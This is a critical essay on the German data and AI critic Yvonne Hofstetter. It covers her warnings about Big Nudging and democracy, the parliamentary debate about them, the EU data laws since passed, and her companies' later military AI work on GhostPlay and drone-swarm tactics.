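The appeal, which first appeared in German in 2015 and became known as the Digital-Manifest, extended the argument from companies to governments. Ordinary nudges include putting fruit at eye level in a canteen or making organ donation the default. Helbing and colleagues warned of "Big Nudging", which would use personal data to fit the nudge to each citizen. A government could then get the behaviour it wanted without involving citizens in democratic procedures. They wrote that the automation of society would follow that of factories and cars.

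Their main example was China's planned "Citizen Score". According to reports at the time, every citizen would get a points account that determined loan terms, access to certain jobs and permission to travel to Europe. Web browsing and friends' behaviour would count too. The warning was fair given the plan, but China hasn't introduced a single national score of this kind. It has since run local trials and published blacklists, for instance of people who ignore court judgments.

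In the appeal, Helbing and colleagues were ambivalent about whether such control works. They argued that attempts to optimise public opinion fail because society is too complex, just as fitness bands might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. They also wrote that whoever controls the technology can win elections by nudging undecided voters. Both claims could be true, since shifting a few votes is easier than running a society well. But they measured neither effect, and they conceded that manipulative technology so far worked only in part. The later experiments on covert persuasion suggest that this concession was right.

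They also claimed that the more others know about us, the less likely free decisions become, but that doesn't follow. A friend may know exactly what you will order in a restaurant, and you still choose it freely. Your freedom is in danger only if the friend uses that knowledge to get you to order something else.

Their case for pluralism is better, and it differs from Hofstetter's. Nobody has a method for deciding whether a whole society should maximise economic output, sustainability, long life or contentment. Often we learn only afterwards what would have been best, so a society that pursues several goals at once copes better with surprises. This argument may convince people who care little for Kant, but it makes pluralism a means to good results. It would fail if a central system ever produced better results, whereas the argument from dignity would still hold.

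### "Das Ende der Demokratie"

In the 2016 book, which Hofstetter dedicated to the European Parliament, two scientists train a learning machine called Ai to be an artificial politician. They continue the reasoning of the appeal, asking why data analysis shouldn't steer a whole society if it can steer millions of people and businesses. The experiment is supposed to show whether machine intelligence is compatible with democracy. Much of the book is fiction, including simulations in which France leaves the euro and imposes permanent border controls.

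In the preface, Hofstetter wrote that it was fashionable to speculate about AI becoming independent, surpassing humans and bringing about their end. She thought it a much more immediate question what happens to free societies when people who hold power over others directly control AI. She also granted that AI could help us understand and manage a complex life. This passage is the most careful statement of her political argument, because it assumes only a government or company with ordinary ambitions and better tools, not a machine with its own plans or perfect control over anyone's mind.

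A few pages later Hofstetter tells the kind of story she had just called fashionable. In 2101 an old woman remembers the "Homeland", where a monopoly and its machine took care of everyone who went along. Democracy had ended in 2033, and the machine's opponents had to live outside in a "Zone". Eventually the machine got rid of the monopoly's experts and began disposing of its followers like used laboratory animals, because it did not distinguish simulated people from real ones. The story fits the preface as long as the monopoly rules through the machine, but by the end nobody does, so readers who remember the ending better than the preface will take away the wrong warning.

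The scholarly paper *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (Hesse, 2020) gives Hofstetter's book only one paragraph and quotes its blurb. Wolfgang Hesse, a computer scientist in Munich, builds his case mainly on three other authors but reaches a conclusion similar to hers. He agrees with one of the three, the sociologist Thomas Wagner, that the real danger is people giving themselves up, not robots taking over. Hesse's own addition is that a privileged group might simply proclaim that machines had surpassed humanity and then govern in their name, in which case elections could continue but the machines' interpreters would have the final say.

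Hesse's remedies go further than Hofstetter's. He would examine large information monopolies for their compatibility with democracy and break them up if necessary. He would also have private universities and think tanks checked against the constitution and democratic principles, and closed if they fail. A state with that power could silence its critics and so damage the pluralism it is meant to protect.

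Jungherr's article bears on the book's premise that a machine could learn to calculate politics, though it doesn't discuss Hofstetter. Such systems need many past cases that resemble the next one. Elections are rare, and each has its own circumstances. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can train a program on how individuals voted. His example is the 2021 German campaign, in which the conservative candidate Armin Laschet laughed at the wrong moment and lost support. No model trained on earlier campaigns would have predicted that. Campaigns can estimate who is likely to vote or donate, at least in the United States, but any advantage should be brief because rivals can buy the same tools.

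Jungherr also sees a danger in the warnings themselves. If people believe that AI secretly decides elections, losers have an excuse to reject the result, whether or not the belief is true. This is a serious objection to a book called "The End of Democracy", but it doesn't count against an accurate warning. Jungherr was also writing in 2023, when he could still call persuasion by chatbots speculative.

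### Her remedies and Petri's reply

Hofstetter demanded that people have a right to something in return for their personal data, perhaps tiny payments, an idea she credited to the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier. If data are the new oil, she asked, "why aren't we the oil sheikhs?" She compared people who contribute data today to factory workers in the early industrial revolution, who contributed their labour but got little of the wealth until regulation came.

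Facebook's entire revenue in 2014 was about $12.5 billion. Shared among its roughly 1.4 billion users, that would have been about $9 each for the year, with nothing left to run the service. Payment also fits poorly with Hofstetter's argument from dignity, because an oil sheikh sells raw material, not part of himself. She could answer that labour is part of a person too, and that wages and labour law make selling it acceptable. But then selling personal data would be wrong only if the terms were unfair.

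Her other demands are more consistent with one another. She wanted people to be able to find out what a company plans to do with their data, how long it keeps the data, what it concludes from them and to whom it sells them. She also wanted people to be free to stay out of digital services without a penalty. And she wanted the EU's data protection regulation as soon as possible, partly because 28 national laws burdened European companies.

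Hofstetter's most original proposal was to process data inside the sensor and send out only a control signal. A smart heating system, for example, may record who is moving about the living room and how humid the bedroom is, but it would transmit only an instruction such as "turn the heating on". She admitted that this would cost more. The design would prevent a company from building a record of the household, though even the control signal can reveal when someone is at home. It would not stop the device from influencing its owner, which it can do without sending data anywhere.

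She wanted Europe to build such technology itself and skip a stage, as Germany did when it industrialised late and went straight to coal, iron and steel. She told the audience, in effect, to build an answer machine instead of a search engine.

Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, considered a German or European Google illusory. He said the European Commission had estimated that catching up with the United States might take €500 billion to €1 trillion. Hofstetter also described a large gap in spending. She had attended a meeting in Berlin about €100 million for IT security over five years, while Google spent 8 billion a year on research and development, about 400 times as much annually.

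Petri took the answer machine for a flippant remark but objected to it anyway, because Hofstetter wanted to preserve self-determination and a machine that gives us the answers would undermine it. He said people sometimes contradict themselves and decide by moral standards, which algorithms perhaps can't yet reproduce. His objection is a good one, because a search engine at least shows a list from which the user chooses, while an answer machine would make the choice, wherever its makers came from. Chatbots now work much like this, and many people use them instead of a search engine.

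Petri preferred to influence the market through a common European standard, backed by fines like those in competition law. He had seen how hard that would be. After the Commission's first draft leaked in December 2011, he said, pressure from companies like Google and Facebook changed it considerably within weeks.

### What has become law

Petri's approach largely prevailed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. It requires data protection by design and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. It also gives people most of the rights to information that Hofstetter listed. The European Court of Justice has extended these rights to some of the conclusions companies draw about people. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision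 if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to an automated decision.

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. It also bans ads targeted using sensitive data such as religion or political opinion. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million, on the platform X. The companion Digital Markets Act requires the biggest companies to get consent before they merge personal data from their different services, a practice Hofstetter had singled out as especially problematic in Google's case.

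The AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to addressing the fears raised in the Digital-Manifest. Since February 2025 it has banned harmful manipulation by AI and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Its stricter rules for high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses, and loosening parts of the GDPR. In late 2026 the Act therefore still applies only in part.

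Nobody has a general right to payment for their data. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, did the reverse and began charging European users who didn't want personalised advertising. The European Commission fined it €200 million in 2025 over how it had offered this choice. Europe still depends heavily on American platforms and phone software.

The law only partly protects negative freedom. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering a disadvantage. But car insurers may offer a discount to drivers who let a device record how they drive. If monitored drivers pay €850 and everyone else pays €1,000, the insurer can call the difference a 15% discount, but drivers who refuse monitoring to protect their privacy pay almost 18% more.

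## The critic who builds the systems

Journalists and hosts usually mentioned Hofstetter's company when they introduced her, and most treated it as a reason to trust her. In her 2013 essay for the F.A.S., she wrote that software was turning traders into babysitters. The newspaper added a note identifying her as managing director of Teramark, which made software for financial markets.

Ursula Münch introduced Hofstetter in the Bavarian parliament in November 2014. According to the printed text of Hofstetter's lecture, Münch said that Hofstetter knew what she was criticising extremely well because she dealt with it "tagtäglich" (every day), and that she knew what was technically possible. Münch thus presented Hofstetter's tie to the industry as expertise, but she treated that of the other guest, the former justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, as something that needed discussing.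 She pointed out that Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger had recently joined a controversial eight-member council that advised Google on deleting search results.

A month later, Deutsche Welle gave Hofstetter's occupation as "Lawyer, big data systems manager, self-declared artificial intelligence evangelist". In the software business, an evangelist promotes a technology, often as a paid job. It is an odd label for someone who, on the same page, called for laws to regulate algorithms. "Self-declared" suggests she had used the word herself, perhaps as a joke.

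### "Eine stille Revolution"

The fullest newspaper portrait of Hofstetter is Jens-Christian Rabe's "Eine stille Revolution" ("A Quiet Revolution"), published in the Süddeutsche Zeitung on 22 October 2016. Rabe met her at the Frankfurt Book Fair, where she was going from interview to interview, followed by a television crew. He had thought it immodest of her to dedicate "Das Ende der Demokratie" to the European Parliament, but he found her the opposite of a megalomaniac alarmist. She was friendly, had an unusually firm handshake and seemed almost irritatingly calm, given her message.

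Hofstetter told Rabe that the publisher had suggested the lurid title. This helps explain why the book's cover is so much cruder than its preface, though she did agree to the title. She seemed a little embarrassed by the mention that Frank Schirrmacher had once called her a key figure in the debate about society's future. She also did not want to be taken for an enemy of technology, since her main job was analysing large amounts of data for public bodies and industry.

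Rabe understood why she avoided labels. He wrote that in the German debate, people were labelled enemies of the future for the mildest scepticism and slaves of Silicon Valley for a hint of optimism. He therefore treated her job as a sign of moderation. He did not ask who would build the second, public internet she wanted Europe to have, or whether her company might want the work, but he did ask how she lived. She followed her own advice, at least as a consumer. She used an old phone that could only make calls and send texts, stayed off Facebook, avoided search engines where she could and connected no household appliances.

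Rabe called Hofstetter's book "ein sehr gutes Buch, das einem sehr schlechte Laune macht" (a very good book that puts you in a very bad mood). In the 2018 paperback, the publisher cut this to "ein sehr gutes Buch". The rest of the printed quotation comes from the summary under the article's headline. There the newspaper wrote that she "actually" had tips for resisting the "Netzkraken" (internet octopuses), but the publisher kept only the tips for resistance. The publisher did not mark any of the cuts with ellipses.

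The shortened version is fair to Rabe's verdict, because he did think the book very good, but it omits his joke and his warning about the effect on the reader. It also keeps the newspaper's description of Hofstetter as a strong critic of the internet, but not her own objection to being cast as an enemy of technology. The publisher's author note, just above the quotation, describes Teramark as a specialist in optimisers and machine learning. The same page of the paperback therefore presents Hofstetter as both critic and manufacturer, without explaining how the two roles fit together.

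### What an insider can know

Hofstetter's work experience is good evidence for her claims about what is technically possible. We can believe her if she says that software can merge records from many police stations and find a pattern nobody expected, because her team built such a system. Carsten Trinitis, who taught high-performance computing at the Technical University of Munich, defended her on similar grounds at the end of the parliamentary evening. He said that he too thought he knew what these machines could do, that she had not dramatised and that her scenarios were quite realistic.

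But a realistic scenario isn't necessarily common. Hofstetter told the audience that the length and timing of people's phone calls, for example at night or at weekends, helped determine their creditworthiness. This was supposedly because people with depression make more and longer calls. When she saw shrugs, she insisted that this really happened. She may have been right about some lender, but she named none. An engineer can build such a program without knowing which lenders use call records, in which countries, or how much the records affect a decision, and the audience needed those facts to judge how worried to be.

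Working in the industry can even distort someone's idea of how common a practice is. Suppose five insurers in a hundred want to score customers by their online profiles, and all five turn to the same software company. Every insurer the company deals with would then be doing it, and its staff could sincerely conclude that the whole industry was.

Hofstetter was also an insider, but not in the part of the industry she criticised most. Her experience was in trading and in systems for the state, and none of her published biographies mentions a job at Google or Facebook. She inferred Google's intentions from the companies it bought, as an outside analyst would, although she understood those companies' products better than most analysts.

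Her view of the state has a similar limitation. She concluded from her fifteen to seventeen years in the business that public authorities had so far taken data protection fairly seriously, and that the trouble began when private companies did the same things. Her example was the Bavarian police, who had paid for an expensive deletion system. But she knew the police as their supplier, on a project where they had raised the legal question themselves. She could not have learned from such projects what the intelligence services were doing, and Snowden's documents had already given a much less reassuring picture.

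Technical experience cannot settle how algorithms affect democracy, because the effect depends on how voters, parties and courts react. Engineers are no better able to judge those reactions than other citizens are.

### The exchange in the Bavarian parliament

After Hofstetter's lecture on 11 November 2014, Münch remarked that she had never seen the president of the parliament, Barbara Stamm, in such inner turmoil at one of these events. Münch then turned to Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and said Hofstetter had described a world with something totalitarian about it, in which people had become transparent, easy to manipulate and open to blackmail. One might say, Münch added, that "die gute Frau hat einen Verfolgungswahn" (the good woman is paranoid).

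Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger said that she was not. Hofstetter had shown very drastically what technology could do, and had included glimpses of the future, "denn nicht alles ist Realität" (because not all of it is reality). She then went further than Hofstetter, saying that Orwell's *1984* was a little fairy tale by comparison. Her concern was whether people could still decide for themselves. She mentioned eCall, a compulsory EU system that would make cars report accidents automatically. It was meant to save lives and would send only limited data, but she said that the more such systems became compulsory, the harder it would be to protect fundamental rights.

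Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger defended Hofstetter's judgement and her call for regulation, but only partly defended her facts. She had conceded that some of the lecture described things that did not yet exist, and Hofstetter had not always made clear which parts did.

Münch asked Hofstetter whether politicians were interested in her warnings. She replied that the public was very responsive but the Christian Democratic parties less so. She hoped the invitation to Bavaria, which the CSU governed, meant this was changing. Later Markus Blume, the media policy spokesman of the CSU's parliamentary group, said he had intended to keep quiet but considered parts of her lecture "fast für ein wenig gefährlich" (almost a little dangerous). He said she had painted a picture of horror, and that Germans who heard how dangerous something was would quickly decide to do without it.

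He had several examples of what happened then:

- StudiVZ, a German social network, had met every German data protection requirement and gone bankrupt.
- Many European countries had introduced digital electricity meters, but German privacy rules had made them so complicated and expensive that Germany still had none.
- After more than ten years of debate, the electronic health card was useless because hardly anything could be stored on it. Meanwhile people were happily sending their heart rates to America through their own devices.

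The example of StudiVZ is weak. By 2014 the network had lost most of its users to Facebook, but it was not bankrupt, and its operator filed for insolvency only in 2017. It could well have failed under any privacy rules, because people join the network their friends use. It had also suffered embarrassing data leaks. The meters are a much better example, because Germany was still far behind most of the EU ten years later. The example of health data supports both sides. Electronic patient records for everyone with public health insurance arrived only in 2025, which supports Blume's complaint about delay. But in December 2024, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that outsiders could get into the new records, so the worries were not just German timidity.

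Blume also wanted people to hear about the benefits. The Bavarian blood donation service had compared tens of thousands of series of blood values, with the donors' consent, and found that it could detect type 2 diabetes much earlier than before, so it could now advise a donor to see a doctor. This is a good argument for analysing data, but Hofstetter could accept it without changing her position, since the donors had consented and benefited.

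He then asked her whether the skilled worker would become a slave who does what the computer orders, or whether the technology would raise people to a higher level of qualification. He admitted that he was sometimes afraid too, perhaps more of Google than of the NSA, but he called fear a bad adviser, especially in politics.

Hofstetter answered that they were really in complete agreement. When she put on her "Technologie-Hut" (technology hat) and looked at what Google had bought that year, she knew that one could use it to build intelligent weapons controls and autonomous drones. She said this alarmed her, but she wanted better technology rather than less of it, such as the heating system that processes its data inside the sensor.

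This was a good answer to anyone who thought her hostile to progress, but Blume had mainly complained about her lecture's effect on the public. A speaker may want better technology and still frighten her listeners into rejecting it altogether. Hofstetter might have replied that he had no evidence of this. By his own account, Germans were happily sending their heart-rate data abroad, which suggests they were not frightened.

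She also left his question about work unanswered, although the lorry driver she had mentioned the year before was exactly the kind of worker he had in mind. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger took up the question and said the matter was still undecided. She described Google's London office, where young people sat close together at screens in open-plan rooms and had brightly coloured lounges to relax in.

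Another listener, Burkhard Freitag, the president of the University of Passau, thought Hofstetter had exaggerated the loss of German programmers to America in her lecture and softened her position somewhat in the discussion afterwards. He said many of the best programmers worked for German carmakers.

### What her company stood to gain

Hofstetter's proposals would have suited her company, Teramark. In the lecture, she said that professors had asked it to hire their graduates because they knew of no other high-technology company of its kind in Germany. Teramark could not, because it needed revenue and projects to employ them, and all the demand came from abroad. She then called for a European digital infrastructure and more European autonomy, and said, "Wir arbeiten daran" (we are working on it).

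In the discussion, she said she was helping to write a strategy paper on such an infrastructure, which was to go to the federal government within a fortnight. She said the infrastructure would need subsidies and would face competitors with billions in cash. So the head of a company without German customers was asking the German state to pay for something that companies like hers could build. She was open about this, saying she spoke "als Unternehmer aus Erfahrung" (as an entrepreneur, from experience) about how hard such projects were to finance. There is no public evidence that Teramark received any money as a result.

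Some of her technical suggestions were close to her own trade. She imagined software agents that would surround a person like a protective layer and check which data leave and where they go. According to a biographical note from the Pirate Security Conference, where she spoke in 2019, she had worked since 1999 for companies dealing with systems of such agents for the arms industry and automated trading. When she described the heating system with smart sensors, she mentioned that German industry was already sending her enquiries.

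Hofstetter's commercial interest doesn't make her proposals bad. A sensor that doesn't share its data protects a household no matter who sells it, and an engineer who had never built anything similar would be a worse judge of whether it works. Her warnings may also have lost her business, since some potential customers must have been in the trade she attacked. But her interest is a good reason to ask someone else what the infrastructure would cost and whether Europe needs it.

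Her business may also have affected what she chose to criticise. In the discussion she praised Big Data businesses that had nothing to do with monitoring people, such as managing ports, containers and lorries or reducing delivery traffic in cities. A year earlier, in the F.A.S., she had used just such a scheme in France, which tracked the driver along with the lorry, to show how a driver becomes part of a machine. She left the driver out of the version for the parliament. Teramark itself sold delivery planning for cities, which makes this the clearest case of her criticism and her business overlapping.

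Hofstetter's seat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board raises a smaller question about her independence. The company published a profile of her that mentions Teramark but not the seat. Thomas Petri, the Bavarian data protection commissioner, said in 2014 that Telekom described itself as the only telecommunications group fighting for a high European standard of data protection. Telekom had a commercial reason to want a common standard, because it would also bind its American competitors. Hofstetter wanted the same standard for her own reasons, and nothing suggests that she took her views from the company.

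### "Der unsichtbare Krieg", 21strategies and GhostPlay

Hofstetter's third book, "Der unsichtbare Krieg" (2019), warns in its subtitle that digitalisation threatens global security and stability. The following year she co-founded 21strategies, which sells artificial intelligence for decisions under uncertainty to military and commercial customers, according to her Rise of AI conference biography, *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter*. She has run the company ever since.

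In January 2023 the arms manufacturer Hensoldt, which makes radars and other sensors, agreed to buy a minority stake in 21strategies. Hensoldt had been the defence electronics business of Airbus until 2017. *HENSOLDT and 21strategies Collaborate on Next-Generation AI for Defense Systems* (Macey, 2023) reported Hofstetter as saying that her team had worked for military research laboratories before applying its methods to currencies and commodities, and was "once again" making them available for defence. This reversed the move described in her 2014 account, in which physicists had taken the methods from the arms industry to the stock exchange.

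The two companies were already partners in GhostPlay, a simulated battlefield for the German armed forces. Sprenger (2023) reported in *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* that the defence ministry paid for it from a €500 million research programme set up during the pandemic. The programmers use satellite pictures and official databases to copy a real landscape "down to the last leaf", as Hofstetter put it. They model enemy weapons on publicly available information, and have drawn on old East German army handbooks for tactics that Russia still uses in Ukraine. The software then plays attacker and defender against each other many times, and each side learns from its successes and failures.

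A simulated Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank, was one of the weapons that learned this way. It learned to fire first at helicopters and armed drones, and later at loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. When its radar showed a swarm of drones as a single cloud, it shot into the cloud until it could tell the remaining drones apart. The researchers had also begun to consider using such decision methods in real equipment.

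In a later study for the army, the software learned to attack air defences. *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success Needs Tactics"), by Borchert, Christian Brandlhuber (chief technology officer of 21strategies) and Schaal, describes more than 1.2 million simulated missions. In these simulations, a swarm of 12 to 16 drones that divided up the work was more likely to succeed than 100 drones that could not.

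The drones search by probability instead of flying up and down in parallel lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 40% chance that an enemy gun is in a certain wood, and a drone flying over would spot it 80% of the time. If the drone sees nothing, the chance falls to about 12% (0.08 out of 0.68), and the swarm looks elsewhere first. The chance doesn't fall to zero, because the drone may have missed the gun. Once the swarm has found a target, other drones or a missile attack it. On 2 May 2024 the researchers demonstrated parts of this tactic with a real swarm.

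This is the control strategy, the step Hofstetter called critical in 2014. GhostPlay, which her own company helped develop, illustrates it much better than her AWACS example did.

### Contradiction or continuation

Hofstetter's warnings seem to contradict her company's later work. In 2014 she said Google's purchases alarmed her because of autonomous drones and intelligent weapons controls, and she ended her lecture by saying that she wanted "us", not machines, to decide how things go on. Less than ten years later, her company was developing tactics for drone swarms and a fire-control system that chooses its targets in simulation.

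She had also complained in 2013 that fund managers could not tell when their programs were reaching their limits. Yet in 2023 she recommended GhostPlay to Sprenger for its "third-wave" algorithms, whose decisions are more human-like and include surprises. Surprises are useful in a simulated enemy, because real enemies are unpredictable, but they are much more doubtful in a weapon. The 1.2 million missions are certainly a tougher test than she thought trading software received, but they all took place in a world the programmers had modelled, and a real enemy may have something they left out.

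Critics of military AI call the worst case a "flash war", a chain reaction between automated weapons much like the flash crashes between trading programs that Hofstetter had warned about. IMI, a German anti-militarist research group, takes up the idea from a February 2026 book by the AI researcher Karl Hans Bläsius. IMI also argues that criticism should extend beyond the United States and the American data company Palantir, because the German government is pursuing a very similar agenda. This argument challenges the view that European technology is safer because it is European.

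Hofstetter could reply that she never opposed the technology or its military use. She had spoken of the AWACS with some respect. She objected to private American companies using such methods on ordinary people, and she had always trusted the state more. GhostPlay works with terrain and weapons instead of consumers' profiles, its client is a democratic state, and Borchert and colleagues call it a "sovereign" German innovation. This is close to the European autonomy she had demanded in 2014. She also told Macey that her company was greatly concerned with the legal and ethical compliance of its systems.

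Her old demand has since become respectable among the Christian Democrats, who had shown little interest in her. In March 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, published *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for Defence and Resilience", by Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues). The paper argues that the armed forces must actively use AI and develop it with industry to deter an attack, and that this requires digital sovereignty. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such arguments much more persuasive, but it can't explain why Hofstetter founded the company two years earlier.

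The second account explains her choice of customer well but is less convincing about the machines, because in 2014 she had asked for technology that was safe for fundamental rights as well as European. A swarm that picks its own targets, be it from Munich or California, raises the question of whether a person still makes the decision to kill. The EU's AI Act answers several of Hofstetter's earlier demands, but as the law firm CMS points out, it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover her company's purely military work.

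Since 2023 she has also represented Germany on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, according to Rise of AI. The board's first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Her experience is as useful there as it was in the Bavarian parliament, but she is now helping to set standards for a market her company sells in.

Her latest traceable statements about her defence work date from 2023. Any statements she made in 2025 or 2026 about military AI and democracy are hard to find, as is any published criticism of the move that names her. It is therefore unclear where she would now draw the line between a machine that advises a soldier and one that decides for him.
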